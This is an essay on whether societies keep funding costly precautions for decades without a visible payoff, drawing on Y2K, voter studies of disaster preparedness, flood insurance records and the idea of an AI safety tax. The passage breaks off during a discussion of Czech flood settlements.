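# Can societies sustain costly precautions for decades without a visible payoff?

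## What makes a precaution's payoff invisible, and what an AI safety tax is

A precaution is a step people take now to make a possible future harm less likely or less severe. Examples include sea walls, vaccine stockpiles, building codes and rules that keep houses off flood plains. Most precautions require people to spend money or forgo gains every year, and if they work, nothing happens. Societies adopt them fairly readily, often just after a disaster, but it is less clear that they maintain them through decades in which the disaster doesn't recur. The question now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) as well, because making advanced AI safe may require developers and governments to spend money or forgo gains for many years with little to show for it.

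Disaster researchers divide spending into prevention, which makes a disaster less likely or less damaging; preparedness, which readies the response beforehand; and relief, which pays for recovery afterwards. The glossary entry *Prevention*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), includes examples such as dams that stop floods, bans on settlement in high-risk zones, earthquake-resistant design for critical buildings, and immunization. UNDRR defines prevention a little more strictly than I do here, focusing on avoiding the harm completely, which few real precautions achieve. Its entry *Preparedness* (2017) covers contingency plans, stockpiles, evacuation arrangements and field exercises.

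Erosion is any weakening of a precaution over time. A legislature can repeal the law or cut the budget, which is easy to notice, but staff can also grow lax, or the task can grow while the precaution stays the same. Political scientists call it policy drift when a rule or budget formally stays the same but achieves less because circumstances have changed.

People who receive disaster relief know what they received, but nobody can observe the benefit of prevention, because it is the difference between the world as it is and a world in which nobody took the precaution. Suppose a levee costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $2 billion flood from 2% to 1%. On average, it saves 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, every year, which is twice its cost. The town's accounts show the $10 million but not the $20 million, because the savings depend on how likely a flood would have been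 without the levee.

### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, shows how far people can disagree about a precaution even after the danger has passed. From the 1960s on, programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1998 became 98. In 2000, a program that sorted dates, checked expiry dates or calculated ages could read 00 as 1900 and get the wrong answer. Nobody knew how many programs would do this, or how many of the microchips inside lifts, pipelines and power stations depended on dates. So in the late 1990s governments and companies checked their systems, rewrote code and replaced equipment.

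Nobody knows exactly what this cost. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) put the cost at $100 billion for the United States, including $8.5 billion of federal money, and cited worldwide estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating office under United Nations auspices, estimated private spending worldwide at $200 billion. Nextgov (1999) reported that a single American telephone company, Bell Atlantic, spent close to $400 million.

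Very little broke when the date came. Some 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, and taxi meters failed in China. The Pentagon lost the ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a botched Y2K repair, according to Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*. (Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, had led Deloitte & Touche's Y2K consulting business, so he knows the subject well but is not neutral.) One serious harm was not discovered until May 2000. A program that screened pregnancies for Down's syndrome at a hospital in Sheffield, England, had been miscalculating the mothers' ages since January, and 150 women had received wrong results. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*.

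Even this record is incomplete. Companies had no reason to publicize bugs they had already fixed, and the Senate Special Committee noticed that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents while reliable news services were reporting many.

The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) pointed out that places that had done little came through about as well as the United States and Australia. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe, the poorer countries, and many small businesses and schools almost entirely ignored the problem. Quiggin also argued that good evidence had arrived in time to change course. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000.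 Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, the best forecast for 2000 was roughly zero. He favored "fix on failure", the normal way of handling software bugs, with thorough repairs only for the few systems that had to run continuously.

One fairly strong reply from defenders of the spending is that countries that started late could do the same work for far less. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of mainframe code in 1996, and that automated tools had brought this down to a few cents by the end. Some countries also just rolled their clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on hand overnight.

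The Center disputed the size of the spending gap as well. Its index took each country's Y2K spending in 1999 and divided it by the number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for the number of computers. By the figures that Thomas quotes, the United States spent about $195 per line and Italy $97. Italy, then, did a good deal more than nothing, and the most popular example on the sceptics' side is weaker than it looks. But the same index goes down to $2 in Bulgaria, and Bulgaria had no serious disruption either. Quiggin also had an answer to the claim that latecomers borrowed the leaders' work: if they could, Australia could have waited and borrowed too. (Somebody had to go first for that to work.)

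Better evidence of what would have happened without repairs comes from tests in which engineers set the clocks forward. Thomas collected several. In 1998 the operators of a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers' clocks to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant and found that the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. Britain's defence ministry discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. The repairs removed these faults.

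The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates in some way. About three of those would have gone wrong, less than half of one percent of the total, but Kraft could only find them by testing all of the controllers. Testing across industries in late 1999 also led analysts to cut the expected failure rate for embedded chips to 0.001%, from the 2–3% they had projected a year or so earlier, according to the Senate Special Committee.

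The evidence supports repairing critical systems, which Quiggin accepts, and counts against checking every office microwave, which some organizations did. It is hard to say much about the large middle ground, such as billing and payroll in big organizations, because no government went back and compared costs with benefits. Australia spent about A$12 billion in total and closed its programme with a 17-page report. In *Y2K*, a look back after 25 years, Quiggin found that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

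The Y2K episode is a poor guide to long-lived precautions for two reasons. First, the incentives favoured spending. As Quiggin observed, a manager who recommended waiting would be blamed, and perhaps sued, for any failure, while one who recommended fixing everything could always credit the fix for the absence of problems. Second, the work had a deadline, so nobody had to defend the Y2K budget in its twentieth year, and programmes that officials had planned to run for years closed within months. The episode does resemble the longer cases in the lack of credit afterwards. John Koskinen, who ran the American effort, joked in American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality* that he could only have become a hero if half the world had stopped and he had restarted it.

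### How much a run of quiet years can teach

Most hazards come with a yearly chance instead of a date, and small yearly chances produce long silences. If a disaster has a 2% chance of striking in any given year, and the years are independent, the chance of 30 quiet years in a row is

0.98^30 ≈ 0.55.

So even if nobody takes any precaution, an official's whole career is slightly more likely than not to pass without the disaster. With the levee, which cuts the yearly chance to 1%, the chance of 30 quiet years rises to 0.99^30, or about 74%. A town that has had 30 quiet years has therefore learned very little about whether its levee works, because that is only about 1.4 times as likely with a working levee as without one.

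Quiet years can still be decent evidence about the hazard itself. Take an observer who gives even odds to two possibilities: the yearly chance of disaster is 5%, or it is 0.1%. Assume for now that nothing people do affects it. Twenty quiet years in a row have a probability of 0.95^20, about 0.358, if the higher figure is right, and 0.999^20, about 0.980, if the lower one is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of the higher figure:

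(0.5 × 0.358) / (0.5 × 0.358 + 0.5 × 0.980) ≈ 0.27.

The observer's probability for the higher risk figure falls from 50% to about 27%. The average yearly risk, weighting each figure by its probability, falls from 2.55% to about 1.4%. Someone who matches spending to risk could now reasonably cut the budget by nearly half. Some loss of concern is therefore a sensible response to the evidence rather than forgetfulness. But this calculation doesn't justify cutting the budget to nothing, because 1.4% is still fourteen times the lower figure.

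This changes if the precaution itself prevents the disaster. Under a perfect precaution every year is quiet, whether the underlying hazard is 5% or 0.1%. Both probabilities in the formula become 1, and the observer stays at 50% after 20 years, or after 200. A precaution that stops nine disasters in ten lowers the two yearly chances to 0.5% and 0.01%, so 20 quiet years move the observer only from 50% to about 48%. An observer who lives under that protection but calculates as if it didn't exist will drop from 50% to 27%, when the evidence supports hardly any change.

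Prevention and preparedness therefore face somewhat different problems. A stockpile of masks has little effect on how often new viruses appear, so a long gap between outbreaks is some evidence that they appear rarely, and a government that then shrinks the stockpile may be reasoning correctly. A vaccination programme, however, suppresses the outbreaks that would show it is needed. To learn whether a preventive measure still matters, people need evidence other than the absence of disasters. They can look at places that went without the measure, as Quiggin did with Italy, run a deliberate test, as the Swedish reactor operators did, or study near misses, which could have become disasters but by luck did not.

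### The safety tax and how it changes with capability

People who write about AI call the burden of this kind of precaution a safety tax. It consists of the extra money and time needed to make a technology safe, and any capability given up to do so. For example, a developer might test a system for another six months before release, or leave out an ability that its engineers can't yet make safe. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and the blogger quevivasbien, presents a formal model built around the idea. In the model, competing developers split their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how competitive they are.

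A single percentage is too crude for most purposes, because the need for safety work changes as a technology grows more powerful. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) suggested instead drawing a curve that shows the level of safety S needed to avert the danger at each level of capability C.

Some problems are what he calls once-and-done. Engineers solved the problem of noisy signals with error-correcting codes, which they can now apply wherever it turns up with trivial effort. On the curve, S climbs until someone finds the solution and then goes flat. Other problems are ongoing. His example is computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes for attack, so S keeps climbing with C. He thinks problems are normally a mixture of the two, and his own examples support this, since error-correcting codes permanently reduce efficiency a little and particular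 security holes often have clean fixes.

Y2K was such a mixture. It was mostly a one-time problem, but many programmers kept the two-digit years and added a rule that, for instance, reads 00 to 19 as the 2000s and 20 to 99 as the 1900s. Such a rule fails once dates pass the end of its range, which in this example happens in 2020. As Thomas pointed out, nobody knows how many systems with such rules are still running.

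To get from the curve to a tax, Cotton-Barratt measures C and S in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months, counting everything spent so far. The safety tax is then the ratio S/C. Some made-up numbers help here:

- Suppose a once-and-done problem takes 5 units of safety work in total. When capability spending stands at 10, the tax is 50%. When it reaches 1,000, the tax is 0.5%, and it goes on shrinking towards zero.
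- Suppose an ongoing problem needs safety work in fixed proportion to capability, one unit for every five. The tax is 20% at every level and never goes away.
- Suppose safety work has to grow faster than capability, as C to the power 1.2. Every tenfold increase in capability then raises the tax by a factor of about 1.6.

Cotton-Barratt argues that the safety tax typically peaks partway through a technology's development and then levels off. The tax starts low because a weak technology is not dangerous. When the technology is fully mature, nothing important is left to discover about making it more capable or safer, so the tax settles at the resources needed to run it safely. In between, society has to fund research into how to be safe as well as the safety measures themselves, which pushes the tax above its final level. He allows that there might be several peaks, or none if the safety research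 finished early. For AI, he puts the peak at around the point where systems become mildly to moderately superintelligent, that is, somewhat more capable than people.

He then lists what makes it hard for everyone to keep paying enough, in his guess at the order of importance: how high the tax peaks, how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and how high the tax stays in the long run. Height matters because a higher tax gives developers more to gain by skipping it. A developer that pays a tax of t has 1/(1 + t) of its budget left for capability, so a rival with the same budget that skips the tax can spend 1 + t times as much on capability. The rival gains almost nothing at a tax of 0.1%, but at 100% it can spend twice as much. At 1,000 times capability spending, the extreme case Cotton-Barratt mentions, hardly any developer would pay without very strong assurance that the others were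 paying too.

Duration matters because each further year means another budget round and, sooner or later, a new government or chief executive who can stop paying. A longer peak also gives people more quiet years to misread. Suppose the observer with even odds on hazards of 5% and 0.1% forgets that the precaution is what keeps things quiet. The observer's probability for the higher hazard falls only to 47% after a two-year peak, but to 27% after a twenty-year peak. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point when he suggests that people may be more willing to fund safety if the spending is close to a one-off. He ranks height first, which seems right for getting an agreement. Duration and the long-run level, which he ranks third and fourth, probably deserve more weight when the aim is to keep an agreement going for decades.

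Safety is a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with a set of contours, each showing the tax that would hold the risk at a given level. Where engineers understand a problem well, the contours lie close together, and a little more spending adds a lot of safety. He suspects they lie far apart for AI, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A society that agreed to pay 10% might get near-certain safety or almost none. The contours may move closer together as people learn from experience, but they won't if the payoff is invisible and people can't tell whether they spent enough.

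### Four ways to measure whether a precaution lasts

Whether a precaution has survived depends a good deal on what you count. Suppose a government freezes an inspectorate's budget in cash terms, a policy known as zero nominal growth. Each year, prices rise by 2% and the number of sites to inspect grows by 3%. After twenty years, the inspectorate's record looks like this.

| Measure | What to check | The inspectorate after 20 years |
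|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Is the law, treaty or mandate still in force? | Yes, unchanged |
| Real spending | The budget after inflation | 67% of the original |
| Spending relative to the task | Real budget per site | 37% of the original |
| Actual performance | Would it catch a violation today? | Unknown without a test |

With this kind of policy drift, a minister could truthfully say that nobody had cut the inspectorate's budget, even though each site now gets little more than a third of the money it used to get in real terms. A promise to keep up with inflation, or zero real growth, would have held the real budget (second row) at 100%, but funding per site (third row) would still have fallen to 55%. A budget may also shrink harmlessly because the task has become easier, as happened when automated tools cut the cost of Y2K repairs to a few cents a line.

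Performance matters most and is the hardest thing to measure, because nobody can count the disasters that a precaution averted. Audits, drills and surprise tests are the usual substitutes. The Sheffield screening service looked healthy in every other respect. It went on testing women at nine hospitals after the date change, and when the results began to look odd, staff assumed that a different mix of women was coming through. The Independent reported that the official inquiry concluded the service's earlier success had "led to a degree of overconfidence" in its processes and software, and that staff had treated the warning signs as acceptable errors. A routine audit caught the fault more than four months after it began.

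## Whether voters reward prevention

In a democracy, the politicians who decide each year whether to fund a precaution usually want to be re-elected. If voters reward them for funding it, several years without a disaster may do little to threaten the budget, but politicians gain little from defending that budget if voters reward only disaster relief.

The best-known study, Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. More recent surveys have found large majorities in favour of paying for prevention. Both findings can be true if voters like prevention but rarely notice who provided it.

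### Disaster spending and votes in American counties

Healy and Malhotra combined data on election results, disaster damage and federal spending for the 3,141 counties and similar units of the United States, leaving out Alaska, which doesn't report presidential votes by county. The data covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They used programme descriptions to sort disaster spending into relief and preparedness. Relief included compensation for farmers' lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness included a good deal of prevention, such as flood-control works and grants for reducing future flood damage to buildings, as well as firefighter training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

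It would be misleading just to compare counties with a lot of disaster money to counties with little. A county on the Gulf coast differs from one in Vermont in many ways that affect how people vote. Healy and Malhotra therefore gave each county and each election year its own baseline, which statisticians call fixed effects. The county baseline absorbs whatever stays the same about a place, such as its geography and old party loyalties. The year baseline absorbs whatever affected the whole country, such as a recession. In simplified form, their equation was

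vote share of the president's party = county baseline + year baseline + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share.

Damage and spending cover the three years before the election and enter the model as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person. The coefficients b and c show whether the president's party did better in counties where disaster money rose more than it did elsewhere.

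For relief, it did. In their fuller version of the model b was 0.454, so an increase from $1 to $10 per person gained the party

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points.

An estimated $27,000 or so of relief spending bought one extra vote. For preparedness spending, the estimated coefficient was −0.136 (standard error 0.104), with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.34 to +0.07. That interval includes zero and excludes any effect close to that of relief spending.

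I trust the preparedness result a little more than the exact size of the relief effect. Presidents seem to steer relief towards their supporters. A county that had given the president's party one more percentage point in the previous election received 1.8% more relief. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but if relief also goes to places that are already moving towards the president's party, they have overstated how much it helps the party. Still, other researchers have also found that voters reward relief, and *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) lists several of their studies. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 may be an exception. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the Republicans lost heavily in the next two elections.

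### What a dollar of preparedness saves

If preparedness achieved nothing, voters would be right to ignore it. To check, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. They found that 1% more spending went with 0.105% less damage, while relief had no significant effect on later damage. They turned this into dollars as follows:

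- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, so 1% more preparedness avoided 0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion, or about $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so that extra 1% cost about $6.7 million.
- Dividing one by the other gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar, in a single cycle.

A levee goes on working after that cycle, but later savings are worth less today, and the levee wears out. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, which come to 17% and 26% over four years. Adding up the savings from all future cycles then gives

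$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15.

The $15 figure is less certain than other writers often make it sound. The standard error on the damage estimate implies savings of anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent for a single cycle, and the total scales with that amount. The figure is also an average, and governments probably build the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledged. But even the low end of the range is above a dollar, so the case that the United States spent too little seems fairly strong.

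U.S. government spending on disasters shifted toward relief between the 1988 and 2004 election cycles. Relief spending rose from $5.00 to $68.18 per person, while spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.41 to $0.53. Preparedness spending rose to $3.55 if new grants to fire departments are included, but most of those grants were related to terrorism. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the shift was partly a response to criticism. After the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, people had mostly complained about how badly the government helped the victims.

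### Why voters might reward only relief

Healy and Malhotra considered five explanations and could test some of them better than others.

**Voters may prefer money that comes to them personally.** Most relief in the data went directly to individuals, while preparedness spending mostly paid for things a whole community shares. When Healy and Malhotra separated the two kinds of relief, they found that payments to individuals won votes but collective relief, such as debris removal, did not. This explanation is the best supported of the five, but it can't be tested properly for preparedness because only 0.4% of that money went to individuals.

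**Voters may not see preparedness.** Reporters cover rescues and relief convoys more than drainage projects. If low visibility were the problem, large projects might still win some votes, but Healy and Malhotra found no size above which voters responded. However, they had no data on news coverage, and even an expensive project can go unreported.

**The wrong president may get the credit.** A flood wall can take years to build and may face its first serious flood under a later president. A separate analysis therefore covered only projects that began and ended within one presidential term, about 45% of preparedness spending. Voters didn't reward those either. This accounts for long construction times but not for the wait until a serious flood, since a wall finished in two years may not be tested for another thirty.

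**Voters can't see what would have happened without a precaution.** A levee's savings, for example, never appear in the town's accounts. Healy and Malhotra didn't test this explanation directly, but they did check whether damage affected the vote differently in counties that had received more preparedness money in the previous cycle, and found no sign that it did.

**Voters may be shortsighted.** Relief spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so voters were not simply responding to the most recent spending. Healy and Malhotra concluded that shortsightedness was probably not the explanation. I think they ruled out only one kind of shortsightedness, because a voter who remembers the past well but cares little about the 2030s would produce the same pattern.

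Malhotra later acknowledged in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, that he and his coauthor had no direct evidence on why voters behave this way.

### How rational voters could punish prevention

Voters may be acting rationally when they fail to reward prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model elections in which voters are fully rational but don't know politicians' motives, and prevention costs money up front but brings benefits over time. They show that voters can be certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention and still re-elect them at very high rates. The same voters would punish an incumbent who spent more.

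In a simplified, invented example of how this can happen, a mayor chooses between a modest levee and a large one. The large one would be worth the price if the mayor built it honestly.

1. **What each side knows.** The mayor knows whether kickbacks from the contractor are part of the plan. Voters see how much the mayor spends but not why, and they may not learn how good the levee is for decades. They think 30% of politicians are crooked, and that goes for any challenger too.
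2. **What mayors do.** Bigger contracts bring bigger kickbacks, so 20% of crooked mayors build the large levee even though it may cost them their job. Only 5% of honest mayors do, because they would lose the next election and get nothing for it personally.
3. **What voters conclude.** By Bayes' rule, the chance that a mayor who built the large levee is crooked is (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 63%. For a mayor who built the modest one, it is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95), or about 27%.
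4. **How they vote.** The town has already paid for the levee, so the election only settles who governs next. A challenger is crooked with a chance of 30%. Voters keep the mayor with the modest levee and throw out the one with the large levee.

About 90% of mayors build the modest levee and win re-election, although everyone in town knows that a large levee, honestly built, would be better. Voters suspect a mayor who builds a large levee of being a crook, even if the mayor is honest, and their suspicion is reasonable given how mayors behave.

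In a related model, from *To Act or not to Act?* (2020), a politician who averts a disaster may also lose support because voters later decide that the measures were unnecessary, as many people did after Y2K. Voters in that model do better when they judge what the incumbent did than when they look only to the future. That fits the levee example, where voters ignore a useful levee because they have already paid for it.

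If Gailmard and Patty are right, telling voters that prevention saves $15 for every dollar spent won't help much, because ignorance isn't the problem. Making prevention money harder to abuse would help more. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory experiment that set up a similar situation. Students playing for real money could contribute to preventing a simulated disaster, but only their leaders knew the true cost, and the leaders could exaggerate it. In some rounds, leaders profited when citizens overpaid. Andrews, Delton and Kline conclude, in the subtitle of their published work on this question, that "Institutions that Constrain Leaders Help People Prevent Disaster."

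Election returns are a poor test of the model because it predicts that politicians will mostly avoid the spending that voters would punish, which should leave little punishment to observe. Healy and Malhotra's estimate for preparedness is slightly negative but too imprecise to count as support. Researchers can at least use surveys to ask people directly whether they distrust prevention spending.

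### What people say when someone asks them

For *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who received no further information, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. From 1985 to 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3% of the combined total.

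Bechtel and Mannino nevertheless presented their results as evidence of public reluctance, since 48% is significantly below half and experts think preparedness is a better use of the money. Later researchers have read the same number as strong support. I lean towards the second reading, though I have some doubt about how much 48% means, because people who have never thought about the question may just split the money near the middle.

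They also asked about a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million, on a river that floods once every ten years, so it would save an average of $2 million a year. Each respondent was given a randomly chosen cost of $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support was about 63 out of 100 at the highest cost and only 5 points higher at the lowest. Most people favoured the dam, but few seem to have weighed its cost against the expected savings.

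Bechtel and Mannino also found that respondents who had been through a disaster were no keener on preparedness than anyone else, whether experience was measured by people's own accounts or by county damage records. Patient people were somewhat keener. When respondents read that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, they moved only about $5 million of the $100 million towards preparedness.

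In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using online samples weighted to resemble the population. They used "prevention" for all spending before a disaster, including preparedness. Before defining any terms, they asked what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% of people mentioned prevention, while 33% mentioned relief. They then explained the difference, warned that more spending might mean higher taxes, and asked which should take priority. Prevention was chosen by 69% and relief by 20%. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

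Respondents then read nine reasons to put prevention first and ten to put relief first, and half saw the prevention reasons first. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for putting prevention first was 0.80 after people had read only the reasons for it, and 0.72 after they had read both sets. Gilens and colleagues took the small drop as a sign that people's convictions were real. But the people who averaged 0.80 on putting prevention first went on to average 0.55 on putting relief first, when consistent answers would have averaged nearer 0.20. Many people seem to agree with whatever sounds sensible, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

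One reason for favoring relief was the risk of corruption in prevention spending, the central problem in the levee example. Respondents rated it between a fair and a good reason, below several others. This is only mild evidence against Gailmard and Patty's explanation, because survey respondents have no particular mayor to suspect.

In the most relevant test, each respondent judged four versions of an imaginary governor running for re-election, who had or hadn't raised spending on prevention and had or hadn't raised it on relief. The governors who spent more had "increased taxes and cut other government programs to pay for it", and the others hadn't raised spending because they wanted to avoid this. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share of people who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention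 and 1.5 for relief.

### What legislators think voters want

Politicians may have wrongly concluded from elections that voters care more about relief than preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) told survey respondents how much their state spent on each, along with the national average and the state's past damage. According to Gilens and colleagues, respondents on average wanted about six times as much spending on both. State legislators, however, believed their constituents cared more about relief.

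Correcting that belief would solve only part of the problem. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on the study, reports that legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to spend on relief than on prevention. That may be sensible, because a legislator who knows that 69% of voters favour prevention could still doubt that they will remember spending on prevention on election day.

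Nicholas Short, one of the survey's authors, has told officials that they have less to fear than they think. He said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of its purpose. Those conditions are hard to meet, because voters often can't judge whether spending is wasteful and their trust depends a lot on who is in charge. Change Research's July 2026 poll, *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community*, found that 63% of Republicans but only 11% of Democrats were confident in the federal government's disaster readiness. A federal programme that lasts for decades will spend many of those years under a party that half the country distrusts.

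### Whether the findings conflict

Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted based on whatever they already knew, whereas Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what the governor had done before asking them to evaluate the governor. Both results can be true if few voters know about prevention spending, which is how Gilens and colleagues explain the difference.

We can roughly estimate how few voters notice preparedness spending. Suppose voters who know about it reward it as much as voters who know about relief reward relief. The top of Healy and Malhotra's confidence interval for preparedness is about 15% of their estimate for relief, so for every 100 voters who notice relief, at most about 15 could be noticing preparedness. If informed voters reward prevention 3.3 times as much as relief, as they did in the governor test, the maximum drops to about 5, though this takes a survey's ratio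 more literally than is justified. Five in a hundred is low, but I find it believable, because a farmer who gets a cheque for lost crops knows about it, while hardly anyone can name the hazard mitigation grants in their county.

Ballot measures provide a useful check because voters can read on the ballot what they would be paying for. Gilens and colleagues found 12 state measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preventing or preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put 11 of them before voters at general elections, and voters approved nine (82%). At the 75% approval rate for all measures that legislatures put on general-election ballots, about eight would have passed. Prevention therefore did about as well as the other proposals legislators chose to put to a vote. This is decent evidence against the idea that voters dislike prevention, but weaker evidence of how they would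 treat proposals that legislators expected to lose.

California's Proposition 1E of 2006 is the clearest case of voters supporting prevention. It authorized $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, mostly for levees in the Central Valley, and won 64% of the vote. It won 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would do little to benefit the county directly. Experts had been calling the levees a time bomb since before Hurricane Katrina, but large-scale action came only after the hurricane, which supporters cited in their ballot argument.

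Publicity may also lead voters to reward prevention. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra called this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. Any goodwill the project earned didn't stop the Bush administration from cancelling it in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle. The project reportedly helped limit the damage.

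Lack of information is probably only part of the explanation, though. Debris removal is easy to see, and it won no votes in Healy and Malhotra's data either. The imaginary governor also had no opponent, no party and no record on anything but disasters, whereas in a real election a voter can prefer prevention and still vote on the price of petrol. Politicians can then neglect prevention without losing votes, even where most people support it. *Austerity Reduces Public Health Investment* similarly argues that preventive health care in 25 rich countries is vulnerable to spending cuts because it is a "quiet" policy with few organized defenders.

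Surveys can show whether people would accept paying for a precaution once they understood it, and election returns can show whether paying for it is likely to win votes, though not why. Neither kind of study follows support for one precaution over decades. Healy and Malhotra's data span almost twenty years, but their study measured how spending in the three years before an election affected that election. Voters had to approve Proposition 1E only once, after which the state could borrow the money, whereas most precautions have to get through a budget every year. The longest comparison in the surveys covers two years, from 2021 to 2023. As Covid faded from the news over that period, support for spending more on relief fell by 3.0 points, and support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6.

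## How attention and money fade after a crisis: pandemic preparedness

Two years is too short to show how far concern about a disaster falls or whether it levels out. Concern about floods can be tracked for much longer, because people act on it whenever they renew an insurance policy or choose where to build. Extra caution lasted about nine years in one flood record and roughly a generation in the other. US funding for pandemic preparedness has also fallen since the early 2000s, though more slowly, and forgetting explains only part of the decline.

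### How long people stay careful after a flood

Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes flood damage, so owners who want cover must buy a separate policy and renew it every year. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used those yearly decisions to track how worried people were about floods. The federal government sets flood insurance prices nationally and doesn't raise a town's premiums after a flood, so a jump in sales should mostly reflect changed expectations.

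Gallagher matched records of flood insurance policies from 1990 to 2007 with records of floods large enough for the president to declare a disaster. For each community, he compared the number of policies per person in the years around a flood with that in the year before it. He controlled for fixed differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, so he was in effect comparing flooded towns with unflooded towns in the same state. If chance determines which towns flood in a given year, the remaining difference is the effect of the flood.

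The number of flood insurance policies per person rose 8% in the year of a flood and was 9% above its pre-flood level a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When a second flood hit the same town, the number rose and fell in the same way. Less costly floods had as much effect as more costly ones.

People also reacted to floods they had only seen on the news. In communities that hadn't flooded but shared a television market with one that had, sales rose about a third as much as in the flooded community, and the effect lasted six years. It made no difference whether the two places had similar flood histories, so viewers don't seem to have considered how relevant the news was to them.

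The size of the jump is odd, because most American towns have decades of flood records and detailed official maps. If a town has had five floods in 50 years, the risk is about 10% a year, and a sixth flood in year 51 should raise a careful resident's estimate only to about 12%. But a resident who counts only the last ten years, and remembers one flood in that time, will go from 10% to 20% after a second, then drop back as the floods become more than ten years old. When Gallagher simulated both kinds of learner, the one with the full 50-year record couldn't reproduce the pattern of sales, and a model that discounted older floods fitted much better.

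Flood insurance sales can fall back after a flood even if no one forgets it, because residents who remember it may move away and newcomers may know only the years they have lived there. Gallagher found mixed evidence for this explanation. Sales fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed close to their new level in shrinking ones, which fits the explanation, but counties with many people moving in didn't differ significantly from counties with few. Worry may not explain all of the original jump in sales either, since households that accept certain kinds of federal disaster aid have to keep flood insurance afterwards.

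A flood can have a longer effect when it teaches people something new. *Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025) examines insurance after one large storm. The increase in insurance vanished within three years inside the official flood zone but was highly persistent just outside it, where buying insurance is voluntary. A likely reason is that people inside the zone already knew they were at risk and were only reminded of it, while people outside learned that the zone's boundary was wrong.

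The best-known evidence on collective memory over centuries comes from what is now the Czech Republic. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) compared the founding dates of 1,293 towns and villages with the dates of seven extreme floods on the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845, and measured how high each settlement stood above the nearest watercourse. Settlements founded in the 25 years after a flood stood higher than those founded in the 25 years before it. In the next 25 years, new settlements stood about as low as those built before the flood.

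Fanta and colleagues concluded that the memory depends on living witnesses and that chronicles don't replace them. The basic pattern is believable, but the explanation is shakier than it looks:

- The rest of the country, which they used as a control area, showed the same rise and fall, and the rise was larger there. They suggest that the great floods hit much of central Europe. That could well be true, but then the control area can't rule out some other cause that pushed new villages uphill in the same decades.
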